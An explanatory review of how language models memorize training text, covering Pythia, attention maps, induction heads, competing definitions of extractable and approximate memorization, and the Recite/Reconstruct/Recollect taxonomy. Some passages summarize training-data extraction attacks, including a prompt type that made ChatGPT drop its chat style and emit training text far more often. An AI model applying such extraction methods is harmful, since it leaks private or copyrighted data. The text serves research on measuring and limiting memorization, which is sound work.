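# Kinds of memorization in language models and how well they match the workings of attention layers

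## What happens inside a language model when it repeats a training text?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions are good. The model can then continue texts that were not in the collection. Given a passage from the collection, it sometimes reproduces the exact words that followed, which researchers call memorization.

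*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of texts that Pythia, a family of openly available language models, reproduces without error. Given the first half of such a text, the model outputs the second half. One example is a passage from the Gospel of Luke with the words "Strive to enter through the narrow door". The paper reports four copies of it in the training data. The other examples include a bare run of numbers from 181 to 202, with two copies, and a blogger's description of himself and his interest in "life, food, cocktails, fitness, and fun", with 52.

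All three texts pass the same test, but probably for different reasons. A model can continue 181, 182, 183 without having memorized that particular list, but the wording of one Bible translation is hard to work out from general principles. Prashanth and colleagues distinguish recitation, reconstruction and recollection, and *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) distinguishes guessing from recalling. These categories may correspond to different processes in the model or only to different sorts of text. It could make sense to put number lists and software licenses in different categories even if the model produced both in the same way.

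The answer matters to anyone who wants to remove memorized text from a model. If particular components recall the text, engineers could switch them off and leave the rest of the model alone. This probably wouldn't work if the model rebuilds memorized passages from the features it uses for all language. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) describe both views and favor the second.

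### One token at a time

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary built by merging fragments that often occur side by side. Common words therefore tend to be single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output, apart from differences caused by rounding errors. Sampling instead draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities.

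To test for memorization, researchers split a training text into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and compare its output with the suffix. Most of the studies compared here use 32 tokens for each part, with greedy decoding, and call a text "32-extractable" if the output matches the suffix exactly. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), lists looser criteria that accept near-copies.

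Luck alone almost never produces a long exact match. Under sampling, the probability of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix and the suffix tokens before it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token suffix in which each token has a probability of 90 percent. The probability of the whole suffix is then 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 gave the exact suffix a probability of about 35 percent, so sampling should produce it in fewer than three attempts on average. Greedy decoding produces the exact suffix only if the right token ranks first at every step, though the margin can be very small.

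A language model may give a text high probability because it memorized the text or because the text follows a predictable pattern, as a counting sequence does. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at how the model computes the probabilities from the prompt.

### Layers, heads and feed-forward blocks

Pythia is a transformer, the design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 and that most current language models are based on. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Pythia 12B, the largest model in the family, with about 12 billion parameters, each vector has 5,120 numbers. The vectors pass through 36 layers, each of which adds something to every vector. The model then computes the next-token probabilities from the last token's vector after the final layer.

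Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions by adding to each token's vector a mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Many transformers run the MLP layer after attention, but Pythia runs the two in parallel and adds both results. The attention block consists of heads, which compute their mixtures independently. Pythia 12B has 40 heads in each layer, or 1,440 in all.

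MLP layers never combine information from different positions, so earlier tokens in the prefix can affect the suffix only through attention heads. This is why the search for different kinds of memorization has concentrated on attention. Dentan and colleagues reason that an exact continuation requires causal links between prefix and suffix, and they look for those links in the attention weights.

This argument holds for the route, but it doesn't establish where the text itself is stored. Earlier studies that Huang and colleagues review describe MLP layers as key-value stores for facts and short word sequences, and other work finds stored facts in attention heads too. Two texts could therefore produce similar attention patterns even if the model drew their words from different places, and attention weights alone would not show the difference.

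### Computing attention weights by hand

Within one head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. In Pythia 12B each of them has 128 entries, because the 40 heads divide the 5,120 among themselves. The attention weight with which token i draws on token j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a query or key, j is at most i, and the sum runs over every position m from 1 to i. The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query and the key point in the same direction. Dividing by √d keeps the products from growing merely because the vectors are long. The exponentials and the division, together called the softmax, turn the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Later tokens stay out of the sum, since the model has to predict them. The head's output at position i is the average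 of the value vectors, weighted by Aᵢⱼ.

A toy head with d = 4 processes the four tokens "the door the door". It uses the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) as both the query and the key for "the", and (0, 2, 0, 0) as both for "door". (In a real head, a token's query and key differ, and Pythia also rotates them by angles that depend on position.) The dot product of a query and a key is 4 if the tokens are equal and 0 if they differ. Dividing by √d = 2 gives 2 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39 and 1.

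For the third token, the second "the", three positions are available. They contribute 7.39, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 15.78, and division gives weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The same steps fill in the other rows:

| Token drawing on others | the (1) | door (2) | the (3) | door (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (1) | 1.00 | | | |
| door (2) | 0.12 | 0.88 | | |
| the (3) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 | |
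| door (4) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

### Reading the triangle

Researchers display such a table as an attention map, in which stronger color marks higher weights. Each row shows how much one token draws on the tokens in the columns, and the upper right half is empty.

The main diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how much each token attends to itself. Its values here are 1.00, 0.88, 0.47 and 0.44. In the third and fourth rows, the cells two places to the left of the diagonal also contain 0.47 and 0.44. These cells start a second line parallel to the diagonal, which appears because the text repeats after two tokens. A longer repetition would make this line longer.

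A vertical bar appears when many tokens attend to the same token. Suppose the first token were a line break instead of "the", and its key had a dot product of 8 with every later query. Its scaled score would be 4, and the exponential of that score would be 54.6, compared with 7.39 for a matching word. The weights in the first column would be 1.00, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.78 from top to bottom.

Dentan and colleagues point out the same features in Pythia's real maps. The main diagonal is always strong, so it does not help distinguish one text from another. Vertical bars appear at line breaks, which they attribute to the model using line breaks to locate a token's position in the text. Slanting lines appear where a passage repeats itself, even approximately. For a text with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix, the lower left quarter of the map contains the attention weights from suffix tokens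 to prefix tokens, so a slanting line there connects the two directly. Each row corresponds to one token and feeds into the prediction of the next. One head's map of 64 tokens contains 2,080 weights, and the 1,440 heads of Pythia 12B together produce about three million, so Dentan and colleagues compared the maps using a classifier, a second, much smaller network that learns to sort them into categories.

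Induction heads account for some of the slanting lines. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes their rule: if token A came before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more probable as the next token. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that two heads in successive layers combine to do this. The earlier head adds to each position information about the previous token, and the later head uses that information to find the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. As a passage repeats, the later head's attention moves forward one token at a time, so the high weights form a line. In the toy text, an induction head at the second "the" would attend to the first "door", so its line lies one cell closer to the diagonal than the line in the table.

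Models use induction heads to predict tokens from patterns in the prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models synthetic token sequences with patterns they could learn only from the prompt, then set the output of all induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, while a model with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Induction heads form during training, and in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time these heads take to form grows with the square of the input length.

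An induction head copies from the prompt. If a suffix only repeats a phrase from its prefix, the model can get every token right without having memorized the text.

### Why the evidence comes from Pythia and the Pile

Researchers need to know that a text was in the training data before they can say a model memorized it, and they need to count the copies to sort memorized texts by how common they are. For most models, nobody outside the developer can do either. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia models to make such work possible. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group published the weights, the training data, the order in which every model processed the data, and 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. It used these to test, for example, whether a text's position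 in the training order affects its chance of being memorized, and found no effect.

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a mostly English text collection of 334 billion tokens as counted by Pythia's tokenizer. For each model size, it trained one model on the full Pile and another on a version with near-duplicates removed, which has 207 billion tokens. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so those using the smaller version went through it about one and a half times, while those using the full Pile may not have trained on all of it. The number of copies of a text in the Pile is therefore only a rough guide to how often a given model trained on that text.

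Researchers also use Pythia because it has a ready-made list of what it has memorized. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, compiled the list by prompting the models with 32 tokens from each training sequence and checking whether they reproduced the next 32. They did not use other open model families because those had different training data for different sizes or had few or no intermediate snapshots. EleutherAI distributes the results as *pythia-memorized-evals*. Prashanth and colleagues, using the twins trained on the reduced Pile, counted about 411,000 entries for the smallest model and 1.87 million for the largest.

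The list covers only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, because running all of the text through a model takes about a third as much computing as training it. It therefore contains all the 32-extractable samples only from those openings, though Prashanth and colleagues describe it as containing all of them from the Pile. They also left out the 160-million-parameter model, whose entries looked so odd that they suspected a bug.

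More recent work still relies on the list. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled entries from it for six model sizes and, to their surprise, could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of them as exact matches. Only a small fraction of tokens were wrong, and they suspect the cause was tiny numerical differences between their hardware and software and the original set-up. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model produces, and one wrong token is enough to stop a text from being an exact match.

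For these reasons, the evidence is limited to one family of fairly small models from 2023. Other models also repeat training text exactly. Cooper and colleagues got the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to output nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from its opening words, and they knew that the book was in a collection used to train Llama models. But Meta has not released the full training data, so nobody outside the company can count how many copies of a given paragraph it contains or apply categories defined by that count.

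## How do verbatim, approximate and extractable memorization differ?

Verbatim memorization means the model's output copies the training text exactly, while approximate memorization allows small differences. Extractable memorization concerns how someone gets the model to produce the text, for instance by prompting it with the text's opening words or by sampling from it many times. Any test has to specify both how close the match must be and how to obtain the text, so the categories overlap. A text can be both verbatim memorized and extractable, and two studies that report "extractable" text may have run quite different tests.

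### Exact copies from the text's own prefix

The 32-token test behind the Pythia list is one case of a definition by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token prefix p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

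The k in "k-extractable" can be confused with the k in "k-eidetic memorization", a term from an earlier paper by Carlini and other colleagues. The first is the length of the prompt, and the second is the largest number of training examples that may contain the text.

Prompt length has a large effect on the result. Carlini and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-Neo family, also trained on the Pile, on a sample that overrepresented duplicated texts. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 33 percent of the texts when given 50 tokens of context, and for 65 percent when given 450. A text that fails the 32-token test may therefore pass with a longer prompt. Most studies use prefixes of 30 to 50 tokens, according to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025).

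The definition also compares the output with only one suffix, so it misses cases where a model responds to a prefix with a passage from another training document. Carlini and colleagues found considerably more memorization when they searched the whole training set for each output, but the search took too much computation to use in every experiment.

### Counting near-copies

Biderman and colleagues paired the yes-or-no test with a graded measure, the memorization score. It is the share of suffix tokens that the greedy output gets right, position by position. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) the formula is, in slightly tidier notation,

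M(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ [xᵢ = yᵢ]

where X is the output, Y is the true suffix, n is its length, and the bracket equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. A k-extractable text has a score of 1.

Comparing by position makes the score sensitive to shifts. Suppose the true suffix is "the old clock in the hall struck nine and stopped", and each word is one token. If the model leaves out "old" and adds another word at the end, the words after "old" move one place earlier, and only the first of the ten positions still matches. The score is then 0.1, although most readers would call the two versions nearly the same.

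Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, handles this better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Here it is 2, while the Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ, would be 9. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the text normalizes it, so that short and long texts can be compared. In 2021, Lee and colleagues proposed counting an output as memorized if it lies within a chosen edit distance of the true continuation.

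Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, credit them with that idea and also report an edit-distance similarity, but their own yes-or-no test uses BLEU. This machine-translation score is based on how many of the output's short runs of tokens also occur in the reference text. Ippolito and colleagues count an output as approximately memorized if its BLEU score is above 0.75. They picked this threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may both overcount and undercount. When they repeated Carlini and colleagues' experiment with this test, they found up to twice as many memorized texts.

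Ippolito and colleagues wanted a looser definition because models can closely copy training data without repeating it exactly. They built a filter that stops a model from completing a run of tokens found in the training data. The filter worked as designed, but the models still produced close variants with spelling errors, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar filter against copying public code. When they slightly changed the style of their prompts, it still produced well-known code in that altered style.

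Some developers now report both exact and approximate memorization rates. Google's report on its open models, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives a higher approximate rate than exact rate, but even the approximate rate is much lower than the first Gemma model's exact rate.

### Prompts that do not come from the text

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) uses "extractable" differently. It calls a text discoverably memorized if the model completes it when given its prefix, and extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct any prompt that makes the model output it. By these definitions, the 32-extractable texts on the Pythia list are discoverably memorized, and the list doesn't show which of them an outsider could obtain. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) also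 uses the two terms for ways of retrieving a text.

Before 2023, prompting with true prefixes suggested that many models had memorized about 1 percent of their training data, but an attack on OpenAI's GPT-2 without access to the data had confirmed only about 600 texts. Either true prefixes were far better prompts, or attackers were already extracting plenty of training text but couldn't verify it. To find out, Nasr and colleagues prompted models whose training data is public with short random snippets from Wikipedia, then searched the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Verification turned out to be the main obstacle, as one billion tokens of output per model contained between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token passages from the training data.

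For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, they could compare both measures on the same 16,647 texts:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The random prompts recovered a little over a third of the discoverable texts. They also produced 618 texts that the model had not completed from their own prefixes, so discoverable memorization is not the strict upper limit on what an outsider can obtain that researchers had assumed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the earlier test missed these texts because it used greedy decoding. The sample has a much higher share of memorized text than the Pile as a whole, so the table shows how much discoverable and extractable memorization overlap, but not how common memorization is overall.

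A test for extractable memorization can miss memorized text if nobody has yet found a prompt that makes the model produce it. With ordinary prompts, ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues then found a type of prompt that made it abandon its chat style, and training text appeared about 150 times as often. The definition can also count text that the model hasn't memorized, because a prompt could contain the text and ask the model to repeat it. Definitions based on the true prefix avoid this problem because the tester can't choose the prompt freely.

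### Sampling more than once

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, but users of real products usually receive sampled text and can repeat a prompt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter, using a 50-token suffix from the Pile. Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at every step except the 37th, where it ranked it second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at that step and never returned to the text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2 percent, or about one attempt in six.

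They call a text (n, p)-discoverable if n independent samples from its own prefix have a probability of at least p of including the exact suffix. Let q be the probability of the exact suffix in a single attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The definition therefore requires

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, which is the same as (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

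n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

For a text with q = 0.01, a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires log 0.1 / log 0.99 ≈ 229.1 samples, which rounds up to 230. The text appears once per 100 samples on average, but 100 samples give only a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

The test can be run without drawing those samples, because one pass of the model over the prefix and suffix gives the probability of every suffix token, and q is the product of those probabilities. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion models, which recover the tokens of a text over a series of sampling steps.

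Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07 percent from Pythia 12B. With enough attempts, sampling would extract 9.04 and 16.07 percent. But if each text must have a 99.9 percent chance of being extracted, sampling from Pythia 2.8B needs more than 169 attempts per text to match the greedy rate. The choice of test can also change which of two models has the higher extraction rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower sampling rate at every number of attempts.

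The same paper also defines (ε, n, p)-discoverable extraction, which combines repeated sampling with approximate matching. An attempt succeeds if the output is within distance ε of the true suffix.

### One wrong token in ten

To compare the definitions, suppose greedy decoding reproduces the clock sentence as "the old clock in the hall struck ten and stopped", with "ten" in place of "nine". At that step, the model assigned "ten" a probability of 0.55 and "nine" 0.40. It assigned 0.97 to every other correct word, including the two after the error.

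The text isn't k-extractable. Its memorization score is 9/10, and the edit distance is one token in ten, or 0.1 when normalized.

A BLEU threshold is much stricter for short texts than for long ones. In its usual form, BLEU takes the shares of the output's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, multiplies them and takes the fourth root. One wrong token therefore lowers all four shares, because every run that contains it fails to match. For the ten-token output here, the shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their product is 0.25, which gives a score of 0.71, below the 0.75 threshold. If the error were in the last word, the score would be 0.88. In a 50-token suffix, one wrong token in the middle would give a score of 0.95.

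Under sampling, the exact suffix has a probability of 0.40 × 0.97⁹, or about 0.30, and seven attempts give a 90 percent chance of seeing it. If one wrong token is acceptable, the version with "ten" also counts, which raises the probability to at least 0.72, and two attempts are enough for the same chance.

| Test | Required match | Way of eliciting the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-extractable | Exact | Own prefix, greedy | No |
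| Memorization score | Share of matching tokens | Own prefix, greedy | 0.9 |
| Normalized edit distance of at most 0.1 | Near | Own prefix, greedy | Yes |
| BLEU above 0.75 | Near | Own prefix, greedy | No (0.71) |
| (7, 0.9)-discoverable | Exact | Own prefix, seven samples | Yes |
| (ε, 2, 0.9)-discoverable, ε = one token | Near | Own prefix, two samples | Yes |
| Extractable, as Nasr and colleagues define it | Exact | Any prompt built without the training data | Depends on other prompts |

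### How much do exact-match tests miss?

Estimating the probability that sampling produces a near-copy used to take too much computation to do on a large scale. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from the original in at most two positions. Drawing samples and counting the near-copies can take about 100,000 samples per text when near-copies are rare. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that needs less computation. At each step, it extends the 20 most probable partial continuations with each one's 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. The last step keeps all 800 complete continuations. Adding up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the true suffix gives a lower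 bound on the probability of a near-copy, and the whole procedure takes roughly as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

They applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models with public data. Prefixes and suffixes had 50 tokens each. Under sampling, a text counted if its probability was at least 0.001. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were:

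| | Exact copy | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strict test in the upper left cell finds about a quarter of what the loosest test finds. Allowing small edits adds more texts than switching to sampling does, but each change finds some texts that the other misses. All the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cutoff, so the looser tests weren't accepting everything. The three quarters that the strict test misses depends on the probability threshold, however. A text with a probability of 0.001 needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90 percent chance of appearing, so someone who only cares about what users are likely to see would set a higher threshold.

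The results for *The Great Gatsby* were similar. Of 4,324 passages that counted as extractable from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 1,606 counted only because near-copies were included. For 1,289 of these, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because at some step the true token was not among the 40 most probable, the only ones sampling could pick. Many of the differences between the near-copies and the original were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel, in which case a near-copy of one edition could be an exact copy of another.

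The undercount also varies with the model and the text. On *Gatsby*, larger Llama 2 models put a smaller share of the near-verbatim probability on the exact wording. For Pythia on the Enron emails, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report that this share rises steeply with model size. An exact-match list therefore probably misses relatively more from small Pythia models than from large ones, at least for this kind of text.

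### A common form for the definitions

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (July 2026) tried to bring these tests under one scheme. They describe an extraction procedure by five components: a model, a decoding method, a rule for choosing prompts, a score, and a rule for deciding whether the score is evidence of memorization. The 32-token test uses greedy decoding and the true prefix as the prompt. Its score is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and a score of 1 counts as memorization. The test of Hayes and colleagues keeps the same prompt but samples instead of decoding greedily, and its score is the probability of a match. Nasr and colleagues changed the rule for choosing prompts.

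Most earlier work left the last component vague. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues require the score to exceed the model's score on comparable text it never trained on. This requirement matters most for short suffixes. With suffixes of ten tokens, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54 percent of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it reproduced unseen passages about a quarter as often. With 50 tokens, it reproduced only 0.74 percent of training passages, but hardly any unseen ones.

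They also distinguish memorized text from extractable text. Under their revised definition, a text is extractably memorized if its score exceeds the threshold and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. Many passages can meet the first condition but not the second. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a recent novel by the same author for comparison. Passages above the threshold cover 68.5 percent of the book. Passages with a 95 percent chance of being reproduced exactly within 100,000 attempts cover 12.3 percent, or 18.7 percent if up to five token edits are allowed.

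The threshold for this book was a probability of 10⁻²¹, which over 50 tokens corresponds to a typical probability of about 38 percent per token. No passage in the comparison novel reached that level once its quotations from older works were removed. Sampling a passage at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. If this approach is right, a failed extraction test is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a text. The 68.5 percent result for the book rests on a single comparison novel, so it is less firm than the figures for extraction.

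### Why the strict test is hard to repeat

Results based on k-extractability are also fragile because the test is all-or-nothing. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the entries they drew from the Pythia list, and they question whether strict 32-extractability is a robust definition. Their sample was small, with 64 memorized texts for each model size, so the failures amount to roughly 6 to 13 texts per model.

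The small numerical differences that they suspect are a plausible cause, since even rare errors add up over 32 tokens. Suppose a change of hardware alters the top-ranked token in 0.5 percent of cases, independently at each step. The chance that all 32 tokens stay the same is 0.995³², or about 85 percent, so about 15 percent of the texts would drop off the list. Their memorization scores, which are computed with the true preceding tokens at every step, would barely change. If the model continues from its own wrong token, as in greedy generation, the rest of the suffix may also be wrong.

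The text before a prefix can have a similar effect. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (October 2026) compares extraction from a bare prefix with extraction when the prefix follows related or deliberately irrelevant text. Some samples remain extractable in every condition. Others change status depending on the added text, and most of these are close to the threshold. Samples near the threshold are therefore less reliable members of a memorized set than those the model reproduces with high probability, although both get the same label in a strict list.

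### Same label, different causes

The definitions in use for large models sort texts by what the model outputs, how probable the output is and which prompt led to it, so even a perfectly repeatable test would not show why the model reproduces a text. The run of numbers from 181 to 202 and the passage from Luke both have a memorization score of 1, and their probabilities under sampling could also be equal. Nasr and colleagues needed a separate filter to remove lists of numbers and repeated blank space, which their definition would have counted as memorized. Counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without a given text, comes closer to identifying the cause, but Carlini and colleagues set it aside because it requires training hundreds or thousands of models.

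## How have memorized texts been sorted by why they are memorized?

Some texts from the Pile pass the extraction test with GPT-2, even though OpenAI did not train it on the Pile. According to the project page for EleutherAI's *Semantic Memorization*, GPT-2's training data may overlap with the Pile, or most competent language models may be able to predict these texts without having trained on them. The group argued that the test is too broad because it treats repetitive text and code the same as a leaked trade secret. The project led to the three categories of Prashanth and colleagues, which later studies of Pythia have either reused or tried to replace.

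### Recite, Reconstruct or Recollect

The scheme is a short decision procedure:

1. Is the text 32-extractable? If not, it does not count as memorized.
2. Does the suffix have a duplicate count of at least six? If so, the text belongs to Recite.
3. Does the text follow a repeating or incrementing template? If so, it belongs to Reconstruct.
4. Everything left over belongs to Recollect.

The names come from everyday ideas about human memory. People recite what they have heard many times, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, and sometimes recollect a fragment they have encountered only once.

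The blogger's self-description has 52 copies, so it counts as Recite. The numbers from 181 to 202 have two copies and follow a template, so they count as Reconstruct. The passage from Luke has four copies and follows no template, so it counts as Recollect.

Because texts are sorted by duplicate count first, texts of the same kind can end up in different categories. One of the published examples of Recite lists the tribes of Israel, each followed by "12,000", and only the names change from one item to the next. It has seven copies, and the same text with five copies would probably count as Recollect.

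Steps 2 to 4 also apply to texts that the model has not memorized. Prashanth and colleagues call any text with at least six copies a "recitation candidate", and define candidates for the other two categories in the same way. They can then ask which candidates the model memorizes.

### What counts as a copy

The duplicate count covers only the suffix. A program slides a 32-token window along every training sequence and computes a hash at each position, a number that stands for the window's contents. If c₁ to c₃₂ are the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary, the hash is

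H = (c₁ + c₂P + c₃P² + … + c₃₂P³¹) mod (10¹⁸ + 3), with P = 60,013.

Identical windows always have the same hash, so the program only needs to compare a suffix with the windows whose hash matches. It compares them token by token, since different windows can also share a hash. The suffix is itself one of the windows, which would explain why the lowest count among the published examples is 1. "At least six duplicates" therefore most likely means at least six occurrences, including the suffix itself.

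Windows can start anywhere, so repeats within one document count too. A chant about "the dirty birds" has a count of four, and all four occurrences could come from the same page. The count excludes copies that differ by even one token, although the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work suggesting that models combine such near-copies when they memorize text.

Prashanth and colleagues studied the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, yet a list of standard Java methods in their examples has 18,963 copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) describes two ways to remove duplicates. Exact substring matching finds repeated passages inside otherwise different documents, while approximate matching finds pairs of whole documents that largely overlap. EleutherAI's tool *pile dedupe* uses MinHash, an approximate matching technique. If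 EleutherAI prepared Pythia's data with this tool or a similar one, boilerplate inside otherwise different documents would have stayed in the corpus, which could explain the many copies of the Java list.

The paper refers only to duplicates "in the Pile", so it is less clear which version of the Pile the counts come from. The code repository, EleutherAI's *Semantic Memorization* (2023), links to separate lists of counts for the standard and reduced Pile. The list for the reduced Pile is the natural match for the models in the study. If the counts came from the standard Pile instead, Recite would include some texts with fewer than six copies in the models' training data.

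Even a correct count is usually lower than the number of exposures, because these models went through the reduced Pile about one and a half times. A text with a count of five would have appeared about seven times on average during training, and at most ten. Recollect is named for remembering something after a single exposure, but the models saw many of its texts several times.

### Why the line is at six

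The cut-off is based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is 2 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 50 percent, and 10 if it gives each one 10 percent.

Memorized texts usually have low perplexity. Prashanth and colleagues asked how far this depends on duplication. For each duplicate count, they compared the perplexities of texts that Pythia 12B had memorized with those of texts it had not. They measured the gap between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

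D = Σₓ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of memorized texts with perplexity x and Q(x) is the share of unmemorized texts with that perplexity. D is zero if the distributions are identical.

As an example with invented numbers and only two levels of perplexity, suppose 90 percent of the memorized texts with few copies have low perplexity, compared with 20 percent of the unmemorized ones. Then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, and low perplexity is a good sign that the model has memorized the text. If the shares among texts with thousands of copies are 90 and 85 percent, D falls to about 0.01, and perplexity barely helps identify which texts are memorized.

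In the real data, the divergence peaked at six duplicates, and the two distributions were nearly the same for highly duplicated texts. Prashanth and colleagues put the boundary at this peak because duplication, perplexity and memorization are related differently on either side of it.

This is a reasonable way to pick a number, but a peak shows only where the gap is widest, not that a text with five copies differs in kind from one with seven. Cut-offs at more than one and more than ten copies predicted memorization no better than the original, but any advantage the original had was too small to make it look special. The curve also comes from a single model.

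### How the template detector works

To find texts for Reconstruct, Prashanth and colleagues wrote rules for two patterns, repetition and counting. Their example of counting is "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".

The detector splits the text at spaces and converts numbers in other bases to decimal. The "0x" marks base 16, so 0xf1, 0xf2 and 0xf3 become 241, 242 and 243. It then separates digits from everything else, which gives eleven pieces:

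23 | : | 241 | , | 24 | : | 242 | , | 25 | : | 243

The detector would exclude a text with fewer than three numbers at this point. This one has six, so the detector checks for a pattern that repeats after a fixed number of pieces, trying each length up to about half the text.

Length 1 fails because it mixes numbers with punctuation. At length 2, the detector takes every other piece and gets 23, 241, 24, 242, 25, 243, which do not rise by a constant step. Length 3 starts with 23, a comma, 242 and a colon, another mixture. At length 4, the pieces fall into four groups:

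| Starting piece | Pieces in the group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23, 24, 25 | Counts up by 1 |
| 2 | colon, colon, colon | Repeats |
| 3 | 241, 242, 243 | Counts up by 1 |
| 4 | comma, comma | Repeats |

The text is an incrementing template because every group either repeats or increments, and at least one increments. For texts that only repeat, the detector runs the same check on single characters.

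The rules are strict enough to miss obvious patterns. One published example of Recollect is program code that defines a function called mode_custom_5, which returns item 5 of a list, and then mode_custom_6, which returns item 6. Any programmer could continue the pattern, but under the published rules the detector seems to reject it because the excerpt begins partway through a line. The excerpt's first piece is a closing bracket and a semicolon, while the corresponding piece in later lines has two more brackets in front, and one mismatch is enough to break the template.

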